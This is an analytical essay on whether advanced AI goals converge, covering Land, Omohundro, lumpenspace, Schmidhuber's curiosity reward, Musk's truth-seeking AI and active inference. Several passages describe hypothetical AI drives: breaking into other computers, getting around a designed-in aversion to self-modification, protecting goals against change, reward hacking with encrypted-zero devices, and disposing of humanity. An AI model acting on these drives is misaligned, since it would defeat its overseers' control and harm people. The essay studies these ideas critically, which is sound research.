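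Next, the researchers would make the camera sharper. The agents would learn that blocks are made of smaller pieces, that there are two kinds of red block, and that the invisible "wind" that seemed to push blocks doesn't exist. Their old models would make bad predictions, so they would have to build new ones. After that, the researchers would give no more rewards or corrections that could change the goals. Each agent would have to assign scores to the states in its new model before it could act.

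The researchers could then ask each agent to rank a set of possible final states. The ranking should take place at the very end of a run, when extra resources or knowledge would no longer be of any use. Otherwise, two agents might both choose to gather blocks as a means to opposite ends. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were exactly reversed. The main hypotheses predict different results:

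| What happens to goals | An agent's rankings before and after | Rankings of agents with opposite goals, after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents restate and keep them | Near 1 where the old goal gave an answer | Near −1 |
| They change without converging | Often well below 1 | No general movement toward 1 |
| They converge on one endpoint | Well below 1 for most agents | Near 1 |

Pairs of opposite goals make this a demanding test. De Blanc's translation method would keep their correlation at exactly −1. Simplification alone would shorten the goals' descriptions in the new model but could leave their rankings opposed.

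A comparison group should receive the same amount of additional training without the sharper camera. If its goals changed as much as those of the group with the camera, the cause would be continued learning rather than a new ontology. Other groups could be trained with and without a reward for short descriptions, to separate the effect of understanding from the effect of pressure to save memory.

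The hardest part would be choosing how the agents restate their goals. If the researchers told them to pick the simplest translation, that instruction could explain why their goals became simpler. The researchers would need to try several rules, including one that keeps every old answer it can, one that lets the agent use its old goal to choose between translations, and de Blanc's. If opposite goals converged under only one rule, the result would reflect that rule. But convergence under all of them, with no convergence in the comparison group, would be the first direct evidence that learning what the world is made of changes what an agent wants in a particular direction.

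## Do means such as gaining intelligence replace the original goal?

An agent alone in a world of colored blocks can take as long as it likes to restate its goal, but it might have less time if it had rivals. If some goals slow agents down, the agents that survive a long struggle might all want similar things. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks they would all want more intelligence. In posts on his blog Xenosystems, he argues that gaining intelligence begins as a means to other goals and ends up replacing them.

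### Land's case for the will-to-think

Land rejects the orthogonality thesis because it places an agent's values outside its thinking, as orders that thought has to carry out. He starts from a point his opponents accept. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself, use its resources efficiently, acquire more of them and invent new methods. He calls these the Omohundro drives, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and adds three claims about them:

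1. Nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones.
2. The greatest of the drives is the drive toward more intelligence.
3. An AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one tied to some outside goal.

The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's conclusion that the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Many people object that an AI with no other purposes would be a disaster for humanity. Land regards this as an expression of fear rather than an argument.

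Land's claim about nature fits human values fairly well, and Pollack finds it plausible. But Pollack replies that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Sweet food, sex and social status all helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people now want each of them for its own sake. Since means can turn into many different ends, Land needs competition to explain why intelligence would win out over the others.

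Land also uses a thought experiment to argue about what a thinking being should choose. In the original version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them. Land thinks this example is too easy, since Gandhi can judge the change in advance. He imagines a different pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could work out only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. According to Jessica Taylor's *Book Review Xenosystems*, he sees refusing it as intentional stupidity, which would probably lose in a fight.

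A paperclip maximizer could use its existing goal to make this choice. Suppose each pill would multiply the number of paperclips it could make by ten, but had a 50% chance of giving it a new goal that produced no paperclips. One pill would multiply its expected output by five. Ten pills would multiply it by about ten million, but the chance that the agent still wanted paperclips would be about one in a thousand. An agent that cared only about the expected number of paperclips would take all ten and almost certainly lose its goal.

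This shows that an agent can have good reason to risk its goal even without any rivals. But the gamble stops being worthwhile when the agent runs out of matter to turn into paperclips, or when it finds a safer way to become equally intelligent. The gamble also doesn't favor intelligence as the new goal, since the agent might end up wanting staples instead.

Land further argues that anyone who refuses the pill has stopped trusting thought and so can't use thought to defend the refusal. But a paperclip maximizer could reason carefully and still refuse. It could trust a smarter mind to predict the effects of its actions without trusting that mind to decide which effects to aim for. Land also argues that a superior mind would solve any problem better, so whatever we want requires us to create one, and a superior mind is therefore what we really want. But we can need a superior mind only as a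 means to what we want, as a commuter needs a train to get home.

### The same means for different ends

Omohundro drew a different conclusion from the drives that Land named after him. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have reason to improve its own code and break into other computers, because both would help it play better. It would usually refuse to change its goal, because without that goal it would play worse or not at all. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagines designers who give a system a "revulsion" toward changing its own code. He expects the system to look for ways around the revulsion, such as building other systems, because it would still benefit from improvement.

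The pressure to become more intelligent can therefore be very strong while intelligence remains only a means. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals also supports this. Even Land's own list of drives can support it, since it includes self-preservation. A commenter on a collection of Land's posts observed that if an agent's idea of itself includes ensuring some outcome, preserving itself means keeping that outcome as a final goal.

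Another participant in the debate imagined a paperclip maximizer that spends most of the universe's history improving its intelligence and makes its paperclips near the end. Until then, an observer might be unable to distinguish it from an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake. The maximizer would have good reason to wait, since making paperclips earlier would set it back against competitors. Finished paperclips would also be no use in a war, as the title of the forum post *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* suggests.

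But if the war never ended, the agent would put off its goal forever, and the goal might never affect anything it did. Bostrom makes an exception for parts of a goal that take up storage but hardly ever affect a decision, which gives Land a little support. An agent that wants only paperclips would still keep its goal as long as it saw some chance of peace, because everything it values depends on that chance.

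Greater intelligence may not always be the best means, either. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* points out that each improvement takes time and computing power to find. If finding one took more than it was worth, an agent would do better to pursue its goal directly or buy better sensors. Competition would then favor agents that stopped improving themselves at that point.

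### Minds loose enough for science

Land's argument requires agents to lose their old goals as well as acquire a new one. In a 2016 essay published on Human Iterations, William Gillis suggests they might, because any AI capable of revolutionary science may need values as loose as a human's.

Gillis bases this on how brains work. The same person uses somewhat different circuits when getting coffee in the morning than when walking across campus in the evening, as if they were different versions of that person. When people learn something that upsets their worldview, many of these versions work on it, including the hungry version and the ones that imagine how friends would react. Gillis thinks humans are good at merging these perspectives because they evolved to argue and reach agreement in groups.

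He expects people would notice a rigid paperclip maximizer and destroy it in time, because it couldn't understand them or exploit an unexpected discovery. A less rigid AI could drift toward an attractor. He links the drive to keep options open to causal entropy, and also mentions the common idea that rationality shifts people's values toward more rationality because the world rewards it.

Revolutionary science may require a mind to consider several competing pictures of the world, but the mind can do that without having competing goals. AIXI, for example, weighs many hypotheses but has only one goal. Nobody can build AIXI, but the planners that Li and colleagues trained also kept predictions and goals separate. Those planners found their way through mazes, which is much easier than inventing quantum mechanics, so the result doesn't refute Gillis. Still, his essay doesn't show that loose values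 are the only solution.

A commenter sympathetic to Land described how a badly designed AI could lose its goal. The goal might be held in a simple module that scores possible futures but doesn't get smarter as the rest of the mind does. The smarter parts could then develop their own drives and find ways around the module. The commenter compared this to humans, who don't always do what their evolved rewards encourage. The AI would have failed to protect its first goal, but it might later settle on another and protect that one much better.

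### The cost of remembering what a paperclip is

The forum writer lumpenspace developed Land's argument from competition in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). He grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. But he claims that agents which value intelligence, open options and a better model of the world will have a systematic advantage over agents with goals like making paperclips.

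According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximizer could compete only if it learned enough science and strategy to dominate its rivals. It would also have to keep "paperclip" meaningful through every change of ontology, keep wanting paperclips after learning that it wants them by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. All this takes work, because the agent must keep translating between physical reality and a human concept of bent wire, while a rival that seeks power deals directly with what is physically there. He argues only that the maximizer might lose a race because of this translation, not that it can't do it.

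Commenters replied that the computation needed to recognize paperclips doesn't contradict even strong orthogonality. Arbital's definition of the strong form allows for the computational difficulty of the goal itself, which includes recognizing paperclips. Someone paid by aliens for each paperclip would have to recognize them too. One commenter added that both forms of the thesis concern minds designed by someone with a deep understanding of intelligence, and that competition will obviously produce some goals more often than others.

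Still, lumpenspace's criticism has a reasonable target, because people often use the thesis to predict what AIs will want. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes writers for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. In a small poll mentioned in the discussion, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals.

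The commenters also disagreed about how hard it is to keep a goal through a change of ontology. One pointed out that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing one's belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. lumpenspace replied that he had in mind a vast increase in intelligence, which a college course doesn't produce. The first commenter noted that the students still count against the idea that a new ontology changes goals. Greater intelligence might change both ontology and goals separately.

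lumpenspace also doubts that an agent could understand the whole universe and not be troubled to find that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that he already knew his own values were an accident of evolution and cared about them anyway. The argument from competition gives an agent no reason to reject a goal merely because of where it came from.

A rival whose goal was intelligence would also have trouble translating that goal into physical terms. Intelligence is not a fundamental quantity in physics, so the agent would have to decide whether a larger memory, a faster chip or a better proof counted as more of it. Those decisions could be harder than deciding whether a bent staple is a paperclip. The paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage only if its goal takes more effort to maintain than its rival's does.

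### How long a small handicap takes to matter

A toy calculation shows how large the difference in cost would need to be. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. The rival's resources grow at a rate g, and the paperclip maximizer's grow at g(1 − c), where c is the share of its growth that it loses by keeping its more expensive goal. After t years, the rival has

e^(gct)

times as much as the maximizer, and this ratio doubles every ln 2/(gc) years. The table assumes that g is 10% a year. Its last column shows how long the maximizer would stay ahead if it had started one year before its rival, which is 1/c years whatever the growth rate.

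| Handicap c | Time for the ratio to double | Time to lose a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 690 years | 100 years |
| One in a million | 7 million years | 1 million years |

Nobody knows how large c would be, but merely recognizing paperclips could take very little computing power. An ordinary image-recognition network needs roughly 10 billion operations to classify a picture, so a maximizer that checked a hundred pictures a second would use a trillion operations a second. That is a millionth of the capacity of a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. The maximizer would rarely need to check at all while it was still expanding. Protecting the goal from unwanted changes might take much more computing power, but the rival would have to protect its own goal too.

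Exponential growth also couldn't continue for long. Humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. An agent that began with humanity's energy supply and grew by 10% a year would need the Sun's entire output in about 300 years. By then, an agent with a 1% handicap would have a rival with about 36% more energy. With a handicap of one in a million, the difference would be about 0.003%. Faster growth wouldn't help the rival, because both agents would reach the limit sooner.

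After that, they would have to spread to other stars, and no ship can travel faster than light. The volume of space they could reach grows only with the cube of the distance traveled. If the maximizer's ships were 1% slower and both agents spread freely, the rival would occupy about 3% more space, and this percentage would never increase.

A small lead could matter more if the agents fought over the same stars and the stronger side always won. Tiny advantages can also add up when many agents copy themselves and compete for millions of generations. But it isn't clear that such a contest would favor intelligence. A commenter on lumpenspace's post pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace answered that ants don't compete with humans for control of the future, and that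 humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is fair for ants, but simple programs might adapt much faster than ants do.

### An agent with no rivals

The argument from competition has less force if one agent wins early and prevents any rivals from appearing. lumpenspace accepts that this is the crux. Such an agent might need to keep an odd goal under competitive pressure only long enough to win, rather than forever.

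He answers that a ruler without rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. In the comments he compared such a ruler to Rome and the British Empire, each of which dominated its own part of the world and eventually broke up. He expects a ruler of the universe either to keep becoming more intelligent or to decay until its parts begin to compete. But an agent that became more intelligent to guard its paperclips would still want paperclips.

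Empires may also be a poor guide, because they consist of people with different aims who can't pass on their goals exactly. A machine could compare every copy of its goal with the original, bit by bit, but this would preserve the goal's text better than its interpretation. After a change of ontology, two distant descendants of the machine could have identical goal files and still disagree about whether bent staples count as paperclips. The competition would start again if they went to war over this disagreement.

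Other commenters thought permanent control might be easier than lumpenspace supposes. One noted that the share of Earth's resources that its largest organized groups control seems to have grown over time. A stable ruler might therefore exist before anyone expands into space, and might then find much the same conditions everywhere. A reviewer of the essay's draft thought the dispute depended on whether an agent without rivals could keep its goal stable. She thought this was possible for narrow goals that engineers could build into a chip, but not for every goal, because some contain hidden contradictions that emerge later.

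Even if agents that wanted intelligence won, they might not want the same thing. Another commenter pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as exploring different kinds of mathematics. Two agents could therefore disagree about which kind of mind to build with the same matter. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor's response to Land, similarly accepts that goals change with intelligence, but not that they all converge.

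Competition would replace arbitrary goals with a desire for intelligence only if it continued for a very long time among agents that can't fully protect their goals, and if keeping an odd goal were enough of a disadvantage to affect who wins. These conditions are hard to meet together, because agents that survive a long competition will probably be good at preventing unwanted changes to themselves, including their goals. The argument is therefore more convincing for early, badly designed AIs than for the superintelligences that Land has in mind.

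## Would every deep enough mind come to value knowledge?

A rival that wanted intelligence for its own sake would have to decide what counted as more of it. Knowledge seems easier to define, and some people expect every advanced mind to value it. All agents need information about their surroundings to achieve much in them. An agent can also try to predict its own observations without knowing what the world is made of. Its predictions will be right or wrong whether the world consists of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet, so a discovery in physics couldn't leave the goal of prediction undefined. AIXI's goal of collecting reward has the same advantage.

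However, the need for information makes knowledge only a convergent instrumental goal. An agent with curiosity as a final goal would want to find things out even if the answers were useless to it. Theorists have precisely defined such goals, and an information-seeking term appears in active inference, a theory of how organisms choose their actions. But a paperclip maximizer could understand all of these goals and still want only paperclips.

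### What a paperclip maximizer would pay to know

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of an answer by how much it would improve the agent's choices. Suppose a maximizer can open only one of two mines. Mine A certainly holds enough iron for 1,000,000 paperclips. Mine B has a 30% chance of holding enough for 3,000,000 and otherwise holds none, so its expected yield is 900,000. Without more information, the maximizer opens mine A. If a survey could show what mine B holds, the maximizer would open B when the iron was there and A when it wasn't, and its expected yield would be

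0.3 × 3,000,000 + 0.7 × 1,000,000 = 1,600,000

The survey is therefore worth up to 600,000 paperclips. A survey of a third mine that the maximizer could never reach would be worth nothing, however surprising the results.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligence would probably investigate the world through calculations like this one. Someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity might find buried treasure, a discovery whose value nobody could have calculated in advance. The essay argues that a calculating mind could learn from such cases that odd things sometimes turn out to be useful, and adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises and digging up strange patches of ground when digging takes little effort.

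The maximizer would have no reason to add a love of discovery to this policy. The essay compares adding one to taking a drug that delights you whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door all day. Similarly, a maximizer that loved discovery would sometimes choose a fascinating experiment over a useful one, and it could foresee that it would make fewer paperclips as a result.

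Its research would also end. In the essay's example, a superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake but doesn't know the best recipe. It might spend a million years and use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

The essay also suggests that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with the more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI wants knowledge mainly for other purposes. But an agent with curiosity as a final goal would have the same reason to protect it that a paperclip maximizer has to protect its goal of making paperclips.

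### Reward for compressing the past

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that is curious in this stronger sense. It stores everything it has ever observed and done, and it has a program that compresses this history by finding patterns in it. Whenever the agent improves the program, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

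reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history so far, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that program p needs to store it. Someone who had recorded the fall of a thousand apples could store the measurements in far fewer bits after learning Newton's law of gravity, because the law predicts most of the data.

Schmidhuber arrived at this formula after trying a simpler one. In 1990, he rewarded agents for prediction errors, assuming they would learn from them. But an agent with that reward will watch random noise forever, since it always predicts noise badly. The later version rewards improvement in prediction instead. A dark room soon becomes completely predictable and white noise never becomes any more predictable, so neither gives the agent a lasting reward. Schmidhuber thinks people choose music in much the same way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs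 so strange that they can't find a pattern in them.

Strictly speaking, this agent wants to learn rather than to know. It stops getting reward from a theory once it has learned it, so an agent that understood everything would get no further reward. Forgetting a theory and relearning it wouldn't help, because the formula subtracts as many bits for forgetting as it adds for relearning.

### Reward for finding out which world is real

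Hutter, who devised AIXI, worked with Laurent Orseau and Tor Lattimore on another kind of curious agent. It starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. When it makes an observation e, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and earns the information gained:

information gain = Σᵥ w(v | e) · log₂ [w(v | e) / w(v)]

In this formula, v ranges over the environments, w(v) is the probability the agent gave to v before the observation, and w(v | e) is the probability it gave to v afterward. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, used here to measure how far the agent's beliefs have moved.

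*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this information-seeking agent with an earlier entropy-seeking agent, which earns more reward for observations it had considered less probable. Suppose both agents find a button that always turns on a green light in half of the possible environments and always a red light in the other half. They also have a coin they know to be fair.

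| Event | Reward for entropy-seeking | Reward for information-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| First press of the button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second press of the button | 0 | 0 |
| Any flip of the coin | 1 bit | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent would flip the coin forever, the same problem Schmidhuber's first agents had with noise. The information-seeking agent ignores the coin because it can't learn anything from the flips about which environment it is in.

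An ordinary agent has to divide its time between exploring and using what it has learned, but these agents only explore. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent learn their environment more effectively as a result. In deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate, their performance eventually approaches the best possible.

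An information-seeking agent can run out of things to want. If it starts with a million equally likely environments, it can expect to gain at most about 20 bits of information in its lifetime, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. Once it has gained them, every action scores zero and it has no reason to choose one over another, whereas a paperclip maximizer that had learned everything would still have a reason to make paperclips.

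The formula also counts every bit equally. Recording the positions of a thousand grains of sand, each to one part in a thousand in three dimensions, takes about 30,000 bits, while a new law of physics might take only a few hundred. Whether the sand counts as knowledge depends on the agent's list of possible environments. The agent learns a great deal by looking at the sand if the list treats every arrangement of the beach as a separate environment, but nothing if it contains a single environment in which chance places the grains. So this goal does need something like an ontology, because the list has to separate the facts worth learning from chance.

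### A box of encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky objected in the question session that an agent with this reward would build devices that encrypt long strings of ones or zeros with a secret key and then reveal the key, rather than spend its time on art and science.

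For example, suppose a device encrypts 1,000 zeros with a 50-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent needs 1,000 bits to store it. When the device then displays the key, the agent can replace the string with a note that it was zeros encrypted with that key. Ignoring the few extra bits this takes, its record of the string shrinks from 1,000 bits to 50, and it gets a reward of 950. (Schmidhuber's exact formula gives 1,000, because it also counts the 50 bits the old program needs to store the key.) The device can repeat this with new keys, and the agent gets the same reward each time, even though after the first few rounds it learns nothing except the keys.

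Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows why the device is so hard to beat:

total reward = (bits each observation took up when it arrived, added together) − (bits the whole history takes up at the end)

The agent therefore does best with observations that look completely random at first and later turn out to contain almost no information. In the example, 1,050 bits arrive in each round and only 50 remain, so the agent gets about 95% of the maximum reward for that much data. It could get closer to 100% by encrypting longer strings with the same key. Observations of nature rarely yield as large a share, because even a good theory of falling apples leaves the wind and measurement errors unexplained.

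The agent wouldn't get bored with the device. In Schmidhuber's theory, boredom means that the agent expects no further savings, and this agent has learned to expect another large saving from every key. Arbital uses the case to illustrate a general mistake. Schmidhuber saw that art and science would score well by his formula, but a powerful AI could consider options he hadn't thought of that score higher by the formula and much lower by what he cared about.

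The best reply concerns computing time. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Moshe Looks, 2010) examines a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk, in which a device uses a random seed of n bits to generate a random-looking string of 2ⁿ bits, then reveals the seed. A 30-bit seed would produce about a billion bits. Looks points out that if C counts only the length of a program, the seed is worthless, because the agent could already have stored the string as a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the beginning of the string. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but the formula wouldn't penalize that.

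Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that does count time, in which C is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Looks estimates that knowing the seed then saves only about log n bits. The program that searches for the seed is about as long as the program that contains it, so any saving has to come from running time. Trying every seed takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, the logarithm of which is n + log n. But writing out such a long string takes about 2ⁿ steps even when the seed is known, and the logarithm of that is n. For a 30-bit seed, the difference is only about five bits.

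However, Looks concedes that the theory is meant for agents that can't search through every seed. A 50-bit seed has about 10¹⁵ possible values, which a computer trying a billion a second would get through in about two weeks. A 128-bit seed would take the same computer about 10²² years. He suggests weighting kinds of data differently, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not for compressing the output of such devices. This might work, but somebody has to choose the weights. If an agent cared about faces because its designers had weighted them heavily, that would be no evidence that deep minds naturally come to care about faces.

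The information-seeking agent largely avoids the problem. In theory it has unlimited computing power, so it would work out a 50-bit key after seeing little more than 50 bits of the string, and would then have nothing left to learn from the device. It would also lose interest in the keys once it concluded that the device picked them at random, just as it lost interest in the coin. But if its list contained only deterministic worlds, each new key would count as 50 bits of knowledge about which world was real, and it might keep collecting keys for a very long time. Engineers could build only a rough approximation of this agent, and their version might again earn reward for decrypting zeros if it treated every decryption as a discovery.

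### Would a curious AI find humans worth keeping?

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has based a plan for AI safety on curiosity. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes a video in which he says that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI" and says the same of maximally truth-seeking AI. He argues that humans are more interesting than gas, dust and asteroids, so an AI that wanted to understand the universe would preserve and extend human civilization.

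Musk calls this an intuition and doesn't claim that humanity is sure to survive. In a 2026 interview, reported in Népszava's *Elon Musk*, he didn't withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”* reports that in August 2026 he told the staff of Cursor, which he had recently bought, that humans would eventually be unable to control AI, so his own company should build it before its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger critical of Musk's views on AI, concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seems very concerned about human survival, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

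Musk's plan combines honesty with curiosity. He says in the video that nobody should teach an AI to lie, but an honest AI could still want nothing except paperclips. Only an AI that wanted to discover truths would have a reason to find humans interesting.

*More on Making AI That Is "Truth-Seeking"*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes two objections to the plan of building a truth-seeking AI. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. When xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that an instruction can go badly wrong, but it is little evidence of what a more advanced system would want for its own sake. The second objection is that success would be fatal to humans, because keeping them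 happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths.

The second objection is stronger because it applies even if Musk gets the AI he wants. Humans may well be more interesting than dust, but *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, argues that a superintelligence could almost always find a more interesting use for our matter and energy, such as building other minds to study.

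Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's storage could hold about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, enough for a lifetime of sensory experience. An AI that could take in a trillion bits a second would receive that much data from a box of encrypted zeros in five minutes. Under his theory, the AI would get bored with a person once it had found all the patterns it could in their life, and bored with the next person sooner, because people have so much in common.

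An information-seeking AI would have a better reason to be careful with us, because destroying people before studying them would lose information about a history that won't happen again. But the AI could keep a detailed record instead, and the supplement suggests that it might preserve our brains or store the arrangement of our atoms in a file. If it did keep living humans, it might learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them alone. Musk's argument therefore gives a curious AI some reason to study humanity before replacing it, but little reason to let people live as they choose.

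### How an agent could become curious

Schmidhuber himself doesn't expect every agent to come to value learning for its own sake. He writes that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would work out when curiosity was useful and explore accordingly, so its curiosity would be a means to other goals. He recommends building curiosity into real agents because working this out takes a lot of computing time, especially when other rewards are rare. He also sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

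Engineers have practical reasons to follow his advice. Schmidhuber reports experiments in which a reward for curiosity helped agents collect their other rewards faster. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call the ability to recognize promising tasks and data in advance one of the bottlenecks to self-improving AI. If engineers solve this by rewarding AIs for pursuing whatever looks interesting, many advanced AIs might be curious because their designers found curiosity useful.

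Training could also make an AI curious unintentionally. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* concedes that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts about what to investigate. It doubts that those instincts would closely resemble human curiosity. For instance, an AI with no interest in the stars might enjoy finding shorter ways to store its own code.

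Even if many AIs became curious, they wouldn't necessarily share a goal. Schmidhuber's formula rewards each agent for improving its own record of its own observations. Two agents using the same formula could fight over the only telescope, and neither would gain anything from the other's discoveries unless it learned about them. An agent could also reverse the formula and try to learn as little as possible. That goal is just as well defined and would remain so through just as many revolutions in physics, although an agent that pursued it from the start probably wouldn't survive long.

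Learning more about the world would not lead a paperclip maximizer to value knowledge for its own sake. It would do a lot of research, but stop when the next discovery was likely to use up more paperclips than it would bring. If engineers trained a robot to make paperclips and also rewarded it for exploring, it might end up caring about both. But it would have learned to care about exploring from that reward, and a robot trained without it could learn the same physics and care only about paperclips.

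## Do free energy, causal entropy or complexity give every agent the same goal?

Schmidhuber's agents seek information because their designers reward them for it. Other theorists have looked for a quantity that every agent maximizes or minimizes, whatever its designers reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed free energy, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a kind of entropy, and several thinkers have seen the universe as moving toward greater complexity. Such a theory might be a description of what all agents already do, a recommendation of what they should pursue, or a prediction that their goals will change. Only the prediction would support convergence, because a description that fits every agent also fits a paperclip maximizer, and a recommendation gives the maximizer no reason to stop making paperclips.

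### Surprise and free energy

In Friston's theory, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. An observation the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Calculating surprise exactly is usually impractical, because the agent would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. Instead it can calculate variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

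F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is what the agent currently believes about it, p(s | o) is what it should believe by Bayes' rule, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose an agent thinks the object in a drawer is equally likely to be a paperclip or a staple. It sees a long, thin glint, which a paperclip would produce 80% of the time and a staple 20% of the time. The glint has a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69. If the agent doesn't change its beliefs, its free energy is 0.92. If it raises the probability of a paperclip to 80%, the divergence disappears and its free energy falls to 0.69. The agent can't lower it further by changing its beliefs, but it can act to make its later observations less surprising.

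Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) argue in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that anything that persists can be described as minimizing free energy. They start with a system that keeps returning to certain characteristic states, as a person's temperature returns to about 37°C. Those states are probable for that system, so their surprise is low by definition. A boundary called a Markov blanket separates the system from its surroundings, and the inside and outside affect each other only through it. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. A theorist can then treat the system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and its typical behavior as reducing free energy.

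Friston and his co-authors call this almost tautological. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. Evidence could refute the theory only after a researcher has specified a particular agent's model of the world. *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) calls a version of the free energy principle that applies to whole paths through time "just a restatement of how physics works", equally true of unintelligent systems. It describes an agent's goals separately, by how desirable the agent finds each path.

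The principle may not even cover everything that persists. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested its assumptions on some of the simplest possible systems, with a few weakly interacting variables and random noise. They found that a physical boundary usually isn't a Markov blanket, because influences travel around the loop of perception and action and leave the inside and outside correlated in ways the boundary doesn't explain. The mathematics worked only for a narrow range of systems in which the agent and its environment affect each other symmetrically, which living things and their environments rarely do.

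Even when a system met those conditions, its average tendency to reduce free energy didn't predict its behavior. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximizes its number of descendants on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do next. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) replies to their critique, and *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines the same problem in two standard physical models. Friston's 2022 paper offers a version of the free energy principle based on whole paths, which doesn't require the system to have settled into a steady state. This debate doesn't affect an AI programmed to minimize free energy, since it will do so whether or not natural systems do.

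### Paperclips as preferred observations

Planning agents in this theory, which is called active inference, choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

G(plan) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[information gain]

E means the average over what the agent expects to happen if it follows the plan. The information gain is how far the agent's beliefs will move. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's knowledge-seeking agent also maximizes this quantity. In the first term, p(o) represents the agent's preferences. The agent gives high probability to the observations it wants and then acts to make them happen.

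To build a paperclip maximizer, a programmer could make preferred observations the ones with the most paperclips:

p(o) = e^(βn(o)) / Z

where n(o) is the number of paperclips observed, β is the strength of the preference, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The plan with the lowest expected free energy is then the one with the highest value of

β · E[n] + E[information gain]

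If β is 0.01, the agent will give up to 69 paperclips for one bit of otherwise useless information (one bit is about 0.69 in natural-log units). If β is 1,000, it will give up less than a thousandth of a paperclip, so it will behave almost exactly like an ordinary paperclip maximizer. If β is negative, it will try to see as few paperclips as possible.

The information term is the closest thing to a goal that all agents share, but the programmer can give it as little weight as they like. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the AI company VERSES, treats reward-seeking as a special case in which the agent has one very precise preference and hardly cares about anything else. The 2022 paper on the free energy principle also shows that leaving out parts of the formula gives other theories of rational behavior.

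| What the formula includes | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Preferences and information gain | Balances getting what it wants against learning |
| Preferences only | Maximizes expected utility |
| Information gain only | Learns as much as possible |
| Neither preferences nor ambiguous observations | Keeps its options open |

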